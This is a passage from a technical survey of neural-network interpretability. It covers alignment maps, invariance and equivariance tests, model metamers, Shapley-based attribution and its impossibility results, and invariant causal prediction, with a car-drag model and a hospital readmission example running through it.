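They suggest plotting how the output changes across the two dimensions. For the false mechanisms, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For a real mechanism, in which the subject's number controls the verb, the two directions were aligned. This check is useful, but it is not a definition. Sutter and colleagues leave "causally independent" informal and admit that two directions can influence each other inside a network even when its normal operation cancels the effect.

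### Penalising complexity and demanding generalisation

Researchers could penalize complex maps rather than ban them. The Pythia experiments offer some support for this approach. For the model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers did so only after the model had begun to learn the task. The linear map's fit followed the model's own performance most closely. The complexity needed for a good fit may therefore be informative about the network even when the best possible fit is not.

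However, nobody has a rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity. If a linear map reaches 90% accuracy and a four-layer map reaches 99%, it is unclear which algorithm the network uses. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Some proposed counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or checked how well the probe could learn arbitrary labels. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that these proposals never settled the argument.

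A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen, so another test is whether the map generalises. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random model but still fitted the trained model perfectly. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. Separating the names is probably the most effective of the simple remedies, and it takes little extra work.

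Testing a map on new inputs depends on choosing inputs that are new in the right way, since new sentences with old names were not enough. It also doesn't rule out every false mechanism. The maps that erased the difference between the two installed algorithms did so on test inputs outside their training data, and the false carry also passed on additions that its map had not trained on. A map can generalise by exploiting regularities in the network, even if the network never uses them in the way the algorithm describes.

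Comparing the trained network with a random one of the same design also takes little work. If the random network scores just as well, the score is not evidence of what training produced. A large gap shows that training made a difference, but not that it produced this particular algorithm. In the verb example, the false link between gender and verbs relies on a direction that controls the verb's number. A random network would probably lack that direction, so the comparison would make the false mechanism look real.

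### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without choosing an algorithm to explain them. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another. If the first network is no closer to its own variants than to the second network, the two probably share an explanation. They call the resulting score congruity. It is 1 when the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 when each is always closer to its own variants.

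They tested this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each network decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between networks that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity between algorithms, as well as whether they are the same.

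Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different mechanisms to complete a sentence with the right name. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one nearly twenty times larger. A car maker might also check whether a retrained drag network still works like the version its engineers examined.

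The method does not identify the shared explanation, so researchers still have to find one and test it, with all the difficulties above. For the language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on earlier studies to identify which parts mattered for the task, and a mistake about those parts would produce variants that don't work alike. Because they compare activations by linear transformation, two networks that carry out the same algorithm could look unrelated if their encodings are curved differently. The similarity measure therefore still relies on the assumption about how networks encode information that caused the trouble for alignment maps.

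## Invariances: explaining a model by what does not change its answer

A claim about a model's mechanism depends on an alignment map, and a flexible enough map can itself supply the mechanism attributed to the model. Testing an invariance avoids this problem because it requires only the model's outputs.

Let *g* be a change to the input and *gx* the input *x* after that change. A model *f* is invariant to *g* if, for every *x*,

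$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

and equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

Taking the average of a list is invariant to reordering, since (2, 5, 11) and (11, 2, 5) both give 6. Subtracting the average from each number is equivariant, meaning that reordering the list reorders the results in the same way. The first list gives (−4, −1, 5) and the second gives (5, −4, −1). Likewise, a network that predicts a car's drag should be invariant to mirroring the car, but one that predicts the pressure on each patch of the car's surface should be equivariant, because the pressure on the left door should move to the right door.

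### The task, the model and the explanation

A task has a symmetry when a certain change to the input never changes the correct answer. Mirroring a car doesn't change its drag, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a network that reads digits should not be invariant to half turns. A trained model's symmetries are the changes that leave its output the same, and the model can miss some of the task's symmetries or have extra ones.

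People also expect explanations to respect symmetries. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates this with a network that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram. Suppose its answer stays the same when the whole trace shifts in time, with any part that runs off one end reappearing at the other. An attribution map should then shift with the trace (equivariance), while a list of the training examples that most influenced the answer should stay the same (invariance).

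Crabbé and van der Schaar transformed inputs and scored explanation methods by how closely the new explanations matched the expected ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They mostly used networks designed to be exactly invariant, so any score below 1 was due to the explanation method. Gradient SHAP, which compares an input with a randomly chosen baseline, gave different maps for a picture of a T-shirt and a shifted copy, although the network's output was identical. A baseline that shifting leaves unchanged, such as a uniformly black picture, avoids this problem. Methods that rank training examples by the network's loss always passed, because the loss depends only on the output. Methods that use internal activations passed only at invariant layers.

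Averaging an explanation over all the shifts makes any method stable without making the explanation true. For example, an attribution map that gives every moment of a heartbeat the same score also shifts perfectly, but it gives a doctor no information. Stability is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation of an invariant model is good, although instability can reveal a bad one.

The test is also hard to interpret when the model is only roughly invariant. In one image network, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients, on which many attribution methods rely, lost their equivariance. For example, the function 0.001 sin(1000*x*) never changes by more than 0.002, but its slope ranges from −1 to 1. A gradient-based map of such a model could change completely and still describe its gradients correctly.

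### Measuring a learned invariance

A network that learned its invariances from data rarely has them exactly. Researchers usually measure the shortfall by taking *N* inputs, sampling *K* transformations, and averaging the change in the output:

$$E = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d\big(f(x_i),\, f(g_j x_i)\big)$$

For the drag network, *d* could be the absolute difference between two estimates. For a classifier, it could measure how much two sets of class probabilities differ. *ISLA* (2026) uses a relative version for networks that predict pressure and friction over the surface of a car. When a transformation such as rotation should also change the output, *ISLA* undoes that change before comparing.

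Some of the measured change may come from rounding rather than from what the network learned. The invariances built into the ISLA network held to about three parts in a trillion with high-precision arithmetic. The errors were larger at ordinary precision because some cells less than a millimetre across lay at coordinates measured in metres, so rounding changed their areas and directions in the fourth digit.

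An average can also hide a serious failure. If 99 shifts leave a drag estimate unchanged and one changes it by 0.1, the average change is only 0.001. *ISLA* reports medians over eight cases, so three of them could be badly wrong without affecting the median.

Small errors can also add up when an invariance is only approximate. If shifting a car by one millimetre never changes a model's drag estimate, then shifting it by a metre doesn't either, because a metre is a thousand such shifts. But if each millimetre can change the estimate by up to 0.0001, a metre can change it by up to 0.1, a third of a typical car's drag coefficient.

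The score applies only to the kinds of input and transformation used to compute it. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found that small two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits stayed about as invariant on a completely different set of images, but it cites an earlier study in which a five-layer network's learned invariance deteriorated on unfamiliar data. Engineers who plan to use a drag network on vans should therefore measure its invariances on vans.

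*SEIS* (2026) points out that measures of this kind treat everything inside the network as a black box. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that they can miss changes in the network's internal representation. Its experiments altered a part of the representation that the final classifier ignores. This changed how easily one could tell from the representation that a picture had been flipped or cropped, but it didn't change any predictions.

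### Using a symmetry to read the weights

A symmetry of the task can also help researchers find a mechanism. Ordinary training leaves a network's internal coordinates free to mix arbitrarily, and *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to remove much of that freedom.

Small transformers were trained to classify points from examples. Each prompt contained 64 labelled points and one unlabelled point, with seven coordinates per point and three possible classes. Each class had a hidden direction, and a point belonged to the class whose direction it matched best. The directions changed with every prompt, so the transformer had to infer them from the examples. It did about as well as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard methods fitted afresh to each prompt, but its weights had no pattern that anyone could read.

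The task has three symmetries. Renumbering the seven coordinates in the same way for every point leaves the correct answer alone, and so does reordering the examples. Renaming the classes renames the answer in the same way. Attention already respects the reordering of examples. To make every layer respect the other two symmetries, Lutz and colleagues shuffled the layer's input during training and unshuffled what the layer computed:

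$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top$$

Here *Z* is a table with one row per point, seven columns for its coordinates and three for its class label. The matrix *P* shuffles the coordinate columns among themselves and the label columns among themselves, and its transpose restores their original order. The researchers drew a new shuffle for every layer and every prompt, because the weights could have adapted to a fixed one.

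This invariance should make the weights regular. Each layer has two 10 × 10 weight matrices. One determines how strongly each point attends to each example, and the other determines what the layer then copies across. If swapping coordinates 1 and 2 must not change the model's answer, the weight linking coordinate 1 to itself has to equal the weight linking coordinate 2 to itself. The same reasoning, applied to every possible shuffle, reduces the 100 weights in a matrix to six distinct values: a coordinate with itself, a coordinate with another coordinate, a label with itself, a label with another label, and the two kinds of link between coordinates and labels.

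So much of the regularity follows from the shuffling alone. What training added was that three of these values came out near zero, and that the weight between different labels was about −½ times the weight of a label with itself. Each matrix then needs only two numbers, one for coordinates and one for labels, and the whole computation becomes

$$A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha_\ell \tilde X_\ell X_\ell^\top + \gamma_\ell \tilde Y^c_\ell (Y^c_\ell)^\top\big)$$

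$$\tilde X_{\ell+1} = \tilde X_\ell + \alpha'_\ell A_\ell X_\ell, \qquad \tilde Y_{\ell+1} = \tilde Y_\ell + \gamma'_\ell A_\ell Y^c_\ell$$

Symbols with a tilde cover all 65 points, and the others cover only the 64 examples. *X* holds coordinates, *Y* holds labels, and the superscript *c* means that the average across classes has been subtracted. Each layer compares every point's coordinates and labels with those of the examples. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds a weighted average of the examples' coordinates and labels to the point's own.

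Suppose there are one coordinate and two classes, with an example of class A at 2, an example of class B at −1, and the unlabelled point at 1. With α = 1, the point's comparison scores are 2 and −1, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.953 and 0.047. If α′ and γ′ are both 0.1, the point moves from 1 to 1.186, and its label changes from (0, 0) to (0.045, −0.045), which is slightly towards A. In the next layer, the comparison also uses this label, which moves it further towards A.

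In this rule, the points and their labels move together. Many researchers had supposed that transformers learn from examples by imitating gradient descent, which would adjust a classifier and leave the points where they are. Lutz and colleagues prove that if the classes are clearly separated, the unlabelled point starts closer to the right one, and α is large enough, the point's advantage grows by a factor of at least 1 + α′ per layer. The training task doesn't guarantee such a separation.

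### How well the rule fits

Lutz and colleagues compared the shuffled transformer with one they had trained without shuffling. They averaged the predictions of five training runs of each kind, and the probabilities the two gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks. The models also responded similarly to small changes in the unlabelled point (a rank correlation above 0.95), but agreed less closely on which examples they relied on (about 0.8).

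The figure of 0.98 compares two trained networks and does not measure how well the written rule fits. The rule fits the ordinary transformer's outputs less well, with an R² of about 0.9, so it is a good summary but leaves about a tenth of the variation in those probabilities unexplained. A version with a third number per matrix reaches about 0.96.

Lutz and colleagues conclude that shuffling changes the parameters but preserves the algorithm. Their comparisons cover only outputs and how outputs respond to inputs, so they support a weaker claim. For example, two addition programs can agree on a million sums even if only one of them carries digits. Interchange interventions on the ordinary transformer, using the rule as the simple algorithm, would test the conclusion more directly.

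They also trained transformers on related tasks:

- In one, they gave 30% of the examples a wrong label.
- In another, a point belonged to the class with the nearest centre, so its distance mattered as well as its direction.
- In a third, only eight examples had labels. The rule suggests that unlabelled points should help by showing where the clusters are, and accuracy did rise from about 75% to over 80% as the researchers added up to 120 of them. When they replaced the unlabelled points with random noise, the advantage over a standard method disappeared.

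The same weight pattern appeared in all three. Shuffling imposes much of that pattern on any task, so its recurrence is less surprising than it looks. The benefit from unlabelled points is better evidence, because shuffling did not guarantee it and the rule gave a reason to expect it.

The transformers had one attention head per layer and none of the other components of ordinary language models. The method explains a retrained stand-in, which is a poor substitute if a regulator wants to know about the model already in use. It also requires researchers to know the right symmetries beforehand. In the drag network, for example, shuffling length, width and height would destroy information the network needs, because the air comes from the front and the road is underneath.

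### How transformers come to represent symmetries

Developers often teach a network an invariance by adding transformed copies of the training data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this method in small transformers that classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. The transformers learned invariance to rotation, shifting and scaling from few copies. They needed more copies to learn combinations of these, and many more for changes that distort angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction. Invariance learned from small shifts, rotations and changes of scale largely carried over to larger ones.

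Inside the trained transformers, they found a different mechanism for each kind of change:

- **Rotation.** Attention can compare points through inner products, which rotation preserves. The inner product of (3, 4) and (1, 2) is 11. A quarter turn makes the points (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and their inner product is still 11.
- **Shifting.** Attention tended to settle on a single landmark point, and the layer's output then opposed the running vector, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. Points at 2 and 5 on a line are 3 apart, and they are still 3 apart after a shift to 12 and 15.
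- **Scaling.** A normalisation step rescales each vector to a standard size. The attention output was also much larger than the unnormalised signal that bypasses this step, so that signal had little influence.

The landmark finding is informative because invariance to shifts alone would not have shown which method the network used. It could, for example, have subtracted the average position of all the points instead. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained cut-down transformers to confirm that the proposed components are enough to produce the invariance. They have not yet intervened on these mechanisms in the full models, so the evidence that the full models depend on them is mostly correlational.

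### Features that turn with the input

Symmetry also complicates sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. If a network is not invariant to rotation, an image of a galaxy and the same image rotated by 90 degrees produce different activations, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate direction for one feature in each orientation. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained the autoencoder to give both images the same code. They separately learned a matrix that converts the activations for the original image into those for the rotated one. Applying the matrix twice represents a half turn.

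This matrix explained at least 97% of the variation in the turned activations for pictures of simple shapes, 94 to 95% for galaxies and 88 to 89% for blood cells. For galaxies, though, assuming that the activations didn't change already explained 91 to 92%. Classifiers that used the new features were more accurate than those that used features from ordinary sparse autoencoders. In artificial data with known features, the new method also recovered those features better when they outnumbered the dimensions.

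Yet the new autoencoders often reconstructed the original activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic take this as a warning against judging features by reconstruction, and their results on artificial data support this. But accurate classification doesn't show that features are faithful to the network either. The type of a galaxy or cell doesn't depend on its orientation, so a code that discards orientation has an advantage in predicting type, even if the network represents orientation.

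A symmetric task can also make two equivalent networks look different inside. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Rotating them all together loses no information, but it changes the similarity between activation vectors. The vectors for north and east have an inner product of 0 if the units point exactly north, east, south and west, and 0.5 if the units point halfway between these directions. A researcher who compared the two codes by these inner products would conclude that they were organised differently, although any task that treats all directions alike could use either equally well.

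### Inputs that a network treats as the same

The tests so far start with a change that somebody thought of, but a network may also be invariant to changes that nobody would think to try. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for these in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They call the result a model metamer. Later layers receive almost the same input for both images, so the network classifies them alike.

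People then had to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those made from early layers, but for the last layers of ten standard vision networks they did little better than guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. The results were similar for two speech networks, where listeners had to identify one word out of 793. People also struggled to recognise late-layer metamers from networks trained without labels.

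Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. This suggests that the task didn't require the invariances behind these metamers, since other networks good at the task should have shared them if it did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable even when they come from late layers.

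*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, so an engineer could try it on the drag network, which is one of these. A metamer of a saloon might be a crumpled mesh that no one would build. That would matter little when comparing two real cars, but it could matter a great deal in an automatic search for the shape with the least drag, because the search might end at a useless shape that the network can't distinguish from a good one.

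Passing the metamer test proves little. Feather and colleagues note that a model could pass by just copying its input, because only the original image would match its activations. Their search may also find some of a network's metamers more often than others.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network's answer can stay the same when its input changes in ways that matter to the task. The researchers built an image classifier that also runs backwards, from its final numbers to the exact picture that produced them. A thousand of those numbers were scores, one for each class, and the rest did not affect the classifier's answer. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second but received exactly the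 scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as some common networks of the time, and a search on an ordinary network produced similar failures.

They also trained a network to classify points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It classified every test point correctly, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

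Jacobsen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to classify the training examples, but not for using the rest. If whiskers are enough to identify every cat in the training set, the network can ignore ears. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and penalise the network when that classifier succeeds.

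Adversarial training, a common safety measure, may make the problem worse. It teaches a network to keep its answer when someone makes a tiny change designed to mislead it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more likely to miss small changes that altered the correct answer. Feather and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. The two results are compatible because adversarial training can remove odd invariances far from any natural image and still make a network too insensitive to changes close to one.

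### What an engineer can conclude

An invariance can rule out an explanation even if nobody knows the mechanism. If replacing the wing mirrors doesn't change the network's drag estimate for any saloon in a large test, the mirrors can't be why it estimates more drag for one of those saloons than for another. One counterexample refutes a claim of exact invariance. An exact invariance also reduces the testing needed. If the network always gives a car and its left-right reflection the same estimate, a test on one counts as a test on the other.

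An engineer can even give an opaque network an exact invariance without understanding it. If *g* mirrors the car, the averaged estimate

$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(gx)\big)$$

must be the same for a car and its mirror image, because mirroring twice restores the original car and so only swaps the two terms. This is a small proof that the output cannot change, and it holds for every car, including those outside any test set. But it would hold just as well if *f* returned random numbers that it had stored for each mesh. The invariance therefore reveals nothing about how the network estimates drag, or whether the estimate is any good.

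An invariance of the model also doesn't show that the world has the same one. The drag network might ignore the gap between the wheels and the bodywork only because the training cars all had similar gaps. A relationship that stays the same across different environments can be a sign of causation, but that applies to data from the world, not to one model's outputs. For Vinuesa and colleagues' proposal, invariances are therefore most useful when a task requires that something not matter, such as the position of a car in its file. They are less useful to a designer deciding what to change on the car, who needs to know which features affect drag.

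## Causal relations: in the model and in the world

An explanation can be right about what changes a network's drag estimate and still be wrong about what changes the drag of a real car.

### A scanner that seems to send patients back to hospital

Binkyte and colleagues show how this happens with an artificial data set about whether patients return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The hospitals have different policies, which affect readmission, and different equipment, which leaves artefacts of varying strength in the patients' records. The artefacts have no effect on health, but they help to predict readmission because both depend on the hospital.

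| Hospital | Average strength of the artefact | Effect of hospital policy on the readmission score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.3 |

Suppose a model learns from hospitals A and B without receiving the hospital's name. Ignoring noise, it can reproduce the difference between them by starting at 0.2 and adding 0.4 for each unit of artefact. "The artefact raises this model's score" is a faithful explanation, which we can confirm by editing the artefact in the input. But replacing the scanner would not keep any patient out of hospital. The model also fails at hospital C, where it adds 1.4 to the score although the policy there lowers it by 0.3.

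*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The two normally match, but an analyst can change the inputs without changing the object. The analyst can therefore find out what causes the model's output without knowing the causal relations in the world.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

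When several inputs affect an output together, it isn't obvious how much each contributed. Most attribution methods in current use borrow an answer from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let the members join one at a time, record how much the winnings rise when member *i* joins, and average this over every possible order of joining. As a formula,

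$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq U\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\big[g(T\cup\{i\})-g(T)\big]$$

where *U* is the whole team, *n* its size and *g*(*T*) the winnings of the group *T*. The result, φᵢ, is the Shapley value of *i*.

For a model, the members are the inputs, and *g*(*T*) is the output when only the inputs in *T* are known. A network can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst fills in the others and averages the output over their possible values. Janzing and colleagues use a small example to show that the two ways of doing this give different results. The model returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. In the data, *x*₂ is always a copy of *x*₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The input to explain is (1, 1).

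| Known inputs | Average over observed data | Average under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. In the observed data, *x*₁ is 1 whenever *x*₂ is 1, so the average output is 1. Under intervention, the analyst sets *x*₂ to 1 and draws *x*₁ from its usual distribution, so the average output is 0.5.

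With observed data, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Under intervention, *x*₁ adds 0.5 in either order and *x*₂ adds nothing, so *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0. The observational version gives half the credit to *x*₂, which the model does not use.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that averaging under intervention is the right choice for explaining a model. SHAP, the most popular Shapley method, was justified in theory using an observational average, but its software approximated this with the simpler interventional average. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think this made it worse. The observational version is still useful for measuring how much can be learned about the output from an input. For example, an auditor might want to know how well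 a bank's scores can be guessed from an applicant's ethnicity, even if the bank's model never receives it.

One drawback of averaging under intervention is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as *x*₁ = 0 with *x*₂ = 1, or a van's roof on a sports car. *RelShap* (2026) measured how often standard Shapley software creates such "impossible worlds" by breaking known rules of the data. In one group of data sets, it did so at average rates of 64 to 74% under a loose set of rules and 82 to 93% under a stricter one. This does no harm if the model gives sensible outputs for impossible inputs. But on a standard database benchmark, enforcing rules about how the records were derived almost completely replaced the three top-ranked inputs.

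### What SHAP and integrated gradients estimate

SHAP estimates how much each input contributes to the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. If the drag network estimates 0.28 for a saloon and 0.30 for cars on average, the SHAP values for that saloon add up to −0.02. An exact calculation has to include every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, a common version, therefore fits a weighted regression to a sample of them.

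Integrated gradients compares the input **x** with one baseline **x**′, such as a black picture. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same change in output differently. For example, the output of the model *x*₁*x*₂² rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Shapley values credit each input with ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change. Integrated gradients credits *x*₁ with ⅓ and *x*₂ with ⅔, because the output is twice as sensitive to *x*₂ along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

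Supporters of SHAP often point out that Shapley values are the only solution that meets certain reasonable conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind. Its conditions include that the credits add up to the right total and that an absent input gets none. But the theorem applies only after the analyst has decided how to fill in missing inputs. Both columns of the table above lead to Shapley values, so the theorem doesn't determine which column to use.

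### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

People usually want a feature attribution so they can act on it. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would help their application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can fail to answer such questions any better than guessing.

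The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see in a network that estimates drag from tail length alone. Completeness requires the attribution to tail length to equal this car's estimate minus the average estimate, or 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02. Two networks can both give 0.28 for this car and 0.30 on average, even if one lowers its estimate when the tail gets slightly longer and the other raises it. They receive the same attribution, so nobody can tell from it whether to lengthen the tail. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

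Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of reporting the first behaviour when the model has that one. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss gives ½ for each, which already reaches the limit.

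The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with a wide choice of behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods explain those correctly.

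The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP and integrated gradients might still work on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results matter less, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and few people need to know what one pixel does.

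A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. In a partial defence, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, modified versions of SHAP-type attributions and counterfactual explanations are equivalent. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, but it suggests that a method designed for a particular change can do better than a general-purpose one.

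*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, and does not refer to the sum of the attributions.) In the example of the copied input, a model that returns *x*₁ and one that returns *x*₂ fit the data equally well. A faithful ranking puts *x*₁ first for one model and *x*₂ first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs tied.

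SHAP can still be right about the gap it divides up, but it is a mistake to treat an input's share of that gap as a forecast of what changing the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from cancer research, in which a team concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. A value near zero doesn't support that conclusion, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

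They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs changed to test it. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output can't change faster than its input. The drag network could do that many runs in under two hours. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this approach suits narrow questions. That fits Vinuesa and colleagues' advice to explain only what a task requires, though it weakens their case for using SHAP to do so.

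### Finding causes by what stays the same

Researchers cannot show that the artefact is harmless by querying the readmission model. They need data about hospitals. They could replace the scanners and observe the effect, but experiments on the world are often slow, expensive or unethical.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses existing differences between settings to infer causes. It relies on the fact that the relation between an outcome and all its direct causes stays the same when other things change. Suppose the severity of an illness determines how long patients stay in hospital, at two days per point plus some random variation, and the length of stay determines the bill. One hospital charges £500 a day and another £1,000. The bill predicts the length of stay very well within each hospital, but a £1,000 bill means two days in the first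 and one day in the second. Severity predicts the length of stay less precisely, but in the same way at both hospitals.

Invariant causal prediction turns this into a procedure. Call each hospital, or other setting that supplies data, an environment *e*. In the basic version, the outcome *Y* follows

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

where the coefficients γ* are non-zero only for the direct causes, and the error ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of those causes. The analyst takes every subset of the variables and tests whether a single equation of this form fits all the environments. Some subsets pass, and the method reports only the variables that all of them share. In the example, the subset containing only severity passes, while any subset containing the bill fails. Using no variables at all also fails if one hospital has sicker patients.

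If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, it must contain the variables common to all passing sets, which are the ones the method reports. The method may miss causes, and with only one environment it reports none.

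The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- No environment acts directly on the outcome or changes how the causes produce it. Analysts don't need to know what else the environments change.
- No unmeasured variable influences both the outcome and its measured causes. Peters and colleagues relax this in some cases.
- The outcome doesn't feed back into its own causes.
- The relation is linear in the basic version. Non-linear versions exist, but they need harder statistical tests.

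The readmission example breaks the first assumption, because each hospital's policy acts directly on the outcome. If the artefact had no noise, one equation containing it would fit hospitals A and B exactly, and no equation without it would fit, so the method would report the artefact as a cause. Adding hospital C would prevent this error, because no straight line passes through 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3 at equally spaced strengths. Every subset would fail, and the method would report no causes.

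Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, a more direct test than most methods for finding causes have faced. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the strains another. When predicting the effects of a gene, the researchers held back the strain that lacked it to check the predictions. Of the eight effects that the method found and that could be checked, six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and the rival methods got at most two of their top eight right. Eight is a small sample, though, and with a looser requirement for how well the equation fits, only nine of 21 were correct.

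### Training networks to find invariances

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and the number of subsets it must test doubles with each one added, so it can't work directly on a photograph. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to let a network find suitable variables itself. The network learns a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. A representation that included the hospital's artefact should fail this test, because the best use of the artefact would differ between hospitals.

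The idea attracted a lot of attention, but the method has been disappointing. Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that it fails to find the best invariant predictor when there are too few training environments. With only hospitals A and B, for example, a rule that uses the artefact can work equally well at both. Two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, also found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods on a set of image benchmarks. Training on many varied environments is still sensible, but it does not ensure that a network has identified causes.

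### Synergistic, unique and redundant influence

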